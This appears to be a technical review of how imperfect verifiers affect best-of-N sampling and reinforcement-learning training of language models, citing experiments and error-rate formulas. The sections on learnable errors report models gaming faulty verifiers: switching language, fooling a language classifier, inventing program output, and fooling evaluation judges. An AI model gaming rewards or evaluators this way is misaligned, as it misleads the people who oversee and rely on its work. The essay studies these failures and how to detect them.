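In 2024, some researchers hoped that a weak, inexpensive model could match a strong one if it made enough attempts. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, using each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and its extended tests as ground truth. They collected at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

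Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling until a program passes, even with unlimited attempts, because its accuracy can't exceed that share.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct program and subtracted between zero and eight for a wrong one. They shuffled each model's 200 HumanEval solutions 1,000 times to find the number of attempts with the highest average score. That number was often below ten, even though the score had no penalty for making more attempts. When a wrong program lost four points, it was at most five for all the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. For some models,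 the share of wrong answers rose so slowly that many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

On HumanEval, strong models' errors are harder to catch, but weaker models' passing programs are still wrong more often. Iyengar compared 17 models and found that the original tests accepted 31 percent of the wrong programs by GPT-4o and 1.5 percent of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model. Both findings can hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and the tests accept 31 percent of its wrong programs, about 3 percent of its passing programs are wrong. If a model is right 10 percent of the time and the tests accept 1.5 percent of its wrong programs, about 12 percent of its passing programs are wrong.

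The models in the 2024 experiments are obsolete, but the argument about the ceiling applies to any generator paired with a verifier that accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate. The exact ceilings are less certain, because the extended tests also reject some correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues removed the most obvious cases, including 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

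### Stricter verifiers and combined ones

If a verifier returns a score, the user can partly overcome the ceiling by raising the cut-off. Suppose a generator is right 10 percent of the time, and a cut-off lets through 50 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then 36 percent of the accepted answers are correct. If a higher cut-off lets through 5 percent of correct answers and 0.1 percent of wrong ones, the share rises to 85 percent, but each accepted answer takes many more attempts. A few deceptive wrong answers may also get the highest scores. If the top cut-off lets through 0.1 percent of correct answers and 1 percent of wrong ones, only about 1 percent of accepted answers are correct.

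According to the theory in *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the shape of a verifier's ROC curve determines the accuracy on each problem, both for sampling until a candidate passes and for returning the highest-scoring of N candidates. The curve plots the verifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cut-off. Sampling until a candidate passes is more accurate for the same amount of computation, but with unlimited computation the two methods reach the same accuracy. The paper also proves that results with few candidates generally can't predict results with many. With many candidates, accuracy depends on the few answers with the highest scores, which a small sample rarely contains.

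A strict cut-off can also do harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar examined an agent that fixed 32.5 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt each. When a model judge had to approve the fix with a score of at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient cut-off for two and a stricter one from four upwards. (This counts solved problems only, so it leaves out any benefit from not submitting wrong fixes.)

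Another approach is to combine several weak verifiers. With a panel of eight model judges, Iyengar compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. Whether the extra calls helped depended on the questions:

| Questions | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in correct answers accepted | Effect on success with 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 5% more | 3% more | Almost none |
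| GPQA, graduate-level science | 25% fewer | 7% more | 4.8 points higher |

A majority vote makes the verdict that most judges tend to give more likely, whether or not it is correct. On the MATH problems, a third of all the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting made those answers more likely to pass. On a single problem, extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

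Weaver, a more elaborate combination, merges the scores of many judges and reward models into one. When Iyengar used it to pick the best of 4 to 64 candidates, its choice was right on 86 to 93 percent of the MATH problems, compared with about 81 percent when the judges voted. On GPQA, however, its choice was right only about 43 percent of the time, which was worse than using a single judge (46 to 49 percent).

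Mixing generators helps less than expected, for a similar reason. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct tend to fail on the same MATH problems, so mixing them added 1.6 points rather than the five it would have added if their failures had been independent.

Iyengar proposes first labeling a small sample of answers, typically 8 to 64 per problem, and using it to estimate the error rates and their correlations. A program then chooses the generators, the number of attempts and the strictness of the verifier. On new problems, the best version of this method for each setting came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as "use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one setting.

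### Why random errors weaken the training signal

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdicts become rewards. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times, then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward to get the attempt's advantage. It makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

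Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. The average reward is then TPR for correct answers and FPR for wrong ones. With accuracy p, the average over all attempts is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. Subtracting this gives the average advantages:

correct answer: TPR − [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR] = (1 − p)·J

wrong answer: FPR − [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR] = −p·J

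If a fraction p of the sampled answers is correct, a perfect verifier gives correct answers an advantage of 1 − p and wrong answers −p. Random errors multiply both by J, the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR). For example, at p = 0.3, a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 gives correct answers an average advantage of 0.49 instead of 0.70, and wrong answers −0.21 instead of −0.30.

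GRPO then divides the advantages by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled the resulting training as a continuous process. In the simplest version, with w the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate,

rate of change of w = −η · (J / σ) · w²(1 − w)²

Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, show no systematic change if it is 0, and take over if it is negative. In this model, errors that leave J above 0 slow learning but don't change the final result. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free verifier. In the paper's experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming problems with artificially flipped rewards showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

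The estimate of "twice as many steps" is too low for the late part of training. In the same model, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, if the verifier never rejects correct answers, and in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Reducing that share to a tenth then takes about three times as many steps in the first case and ten times as many in the second.

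Verifiers with the same J aren't always equally good for training either. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, accuracy at J = 0.3 reached 16.0 percent when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 percent when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 percent without errors. The division by σ may explain part of the difference. The lenient and strict verifiers compared earlier (TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.2, against 0.72 and 0.02) have the same J. But on a problem that the generator solves 5 percent of the time, σ is 0.42 for the lenient verifier and 0.23 for the strict one, so the strict verifier's signal is almost twice as strong.

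### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes fixed error rates. But if a verifier accepts every answer with some recognisable feature, the model can learn to produce that feature. If 1 percent of wrong answers have it at first, and the verifier makes no other errors, J starts at 0.99. Once every answer has the feature, the FPR is 1 and J is 0.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the correct answer. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent with a correct verifier. Then they built specific errors into the verifier.

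Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Rejecting every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly every correct answer, delayed learning longer but did not prevent it. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model found a way to make the language-identification program misclassify its answers.

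False acceptances harmed training more. When the verifier also accepted numbers close to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Once every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Accuracy plateaued below the level reached with normal training.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 percent with a correct verifier, 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6 percent when it was "python". With "Certainly", the models wrote a polite opening and then mostly did the sum properly. With "python", they wrote a short program, didn't run it, and made up its output.

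Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers with the feature. If this average is positive, rewarding the feature also rewards some good work, and accuracy tends to plateau. If it is negative and the feature is common at the start, accuracy collapses. Rare features with a negative value usually disappear before they can reduce accuracy.

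A verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict how well training will turn out. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted near misses on both sides. But training with the one-sided verifier ended worse, probably because the rewards pushed the model to estimate consistently too high or too low.

Using a correct verifier on every tenth step was enough to delay learning that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required using one on every second step. The models usually kept the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the models learned only from the correct one.

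Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey of 58 studies that the type of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors usually just delay learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, as with the logic puzzles where models listed the labels. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit either reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. The survey's evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical.

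Model judges are especially easy to fool because they can be led to accept even empty answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained judges on inputs that had fooled them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026) studied the effect of errors in an ordinary set of tests, rather than artificial errors, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, using the original tests (about three per problem) for reward in one group of runs and the extended tests (about 105 per problem) in the other. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance and scored both groups with extended tests on 292 other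 problems.

The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on the other problems was only 0.20 points lower. The upper limit of the estimated loss was 0.75 points, well under Zhang's maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points. Almost all the extra reward therefore came from lenient marking rather than better programs, and the leniency did little measurable harm.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Only 47.6 percent were wrong. The others failed for reasons that included faulty extended tests, invalid inputs and time limits. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave 45 and 63 percent.

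Training didn't make false acceptances more common in any of the three models. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program, and 16 sample solutions per problem were enough to predict well on which problems wrong programs would be rewarded. The wrong programs had no simple feature in common that a model could learn. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed, they got the same reward, so training didn't favour the wrong one. But in about 12 percent of the groups in which at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extended tests, so training on those groups did reinforce faulty programs.

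The result is reassuring only for small models trained briefly. Neither group improved much, gaining 2.3 to 2.9 points on the other MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. The average gain was about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of it, and the experiment can't rule out a substantial relative effect. False acceptances didn't increase in a longer run of 800 steps either, but a stronger model might find exploits that these models couldn't.

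### Why studies disagree about tolerance to errors

Published estimates of how much error training can withstand vary widely. Gupta and Joshi compare several experiments:

| Model or setting | Errors in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% on MATH problems, 75.9% without errors |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same, on 30% of questions | Collapse |
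| Programming tasks | Reversed for up to 15% of whole groups | Within 2 points of training without errors |
| Programming tasks | Reversed for 10% of individual answers | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
| Mathematics | Reference answers replaced by the model's own mistakes | 1.5 points lower at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
| Several models, restricted training | Random reversals | 0.2 to 30.7 points lower |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an error. Reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions leaves an average J of 0.2, so the correct signal still outweighs the reversed one. Replacing a reference answer with a wrong answer the model often gives is more harmful than a random error, because it rewards that common mistake. J is negative on that question, since the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one. The same happens when the majority answer is used as the label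 and is wrong.

The training method also matters. The experiment with losses of up to 30.7 points used a fixed number of passes through the data, so models that learned slowly had no time to catch up. It also penalized the model for moving far from its original version. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, training with this penalty settles at a level that depends on J, and more steps don't remove the difference. The experiment also lacked clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the model. In a short test, restoring it raised the score of the model trained with verifier errors by about six points.

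These differences explain why "an imperfect verifier is good enough" and "noisy data is destructive" can both describe experiments fairly. They don't fully explain why the Llama model collapsed at 30 percent, where J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

An improvement after training doesn't prove that the verifier works, either. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on 500 MATH problems from random rewards, which have a J of 0, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The gains mostly disappeared with other model families and on newer problems. The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 percent. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm amplified habits the model already had. Researchers still disagree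 about the cause, but a training run with random rewards is a useful comparison for any claim about a verifier.

### What to measure during training

The reward alone can't show whether a model is improving. If p = 0.3, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41. It rises to 0.90 if the model learns to answer every question correctly, but also if accuracy stays at 30 percent and the model learns to make the verifier accept 90 percent of its wrong answers.

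Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. A developer can estimate both by using a trusted method to check a sample of accepted answers and a sample of rejected ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs, and a check of 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers finds that 90 of the accepted and 10 of the rejected ones are correct. Scaling these results up to all 1,000 outputs gives an estimate that the verifier accepted 540 correct and 60 wrong answers, and rejected 40 correct and 360 wrong ones. The true positive rate is then 540/580, or 93 percent, and the false positive rate is 60/420, or 14 percent.

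These rates need measuring again whenever the generator changes. In Iyengar's comparison, 16 of 19 reward models with a fixed cut-off accepted a larger share of wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. Only 9 of the 19 still did so when Iyengar set a separate cut-off for each generator that let 90 percent of its correct answers pass. If a verifier returns scores, adjusting the cut-off may therefore be enough when the generator changes. Unit tests only pass or fail, so stricter marking requires new tests.

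The second recommendation is to track an independent score alongside the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It describes a model trained to write short fiction, with a judge scoring the stories against a fixed list of criteria. The reward rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that a different model preferred to the untrained model's did not consistently improve. Comparing stories in pairs and adding a new criterion every 100 steps worked better, and the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. People preferred its stories to the untrained model's 70.5 percent of the time.

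The independent score has to come from a source that doesn't share the verifier's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for the final evaluation. A held-out set of problems with carefully checked answers is safer than a second judge. If there is no ground truth, people need to read some of the outputs.
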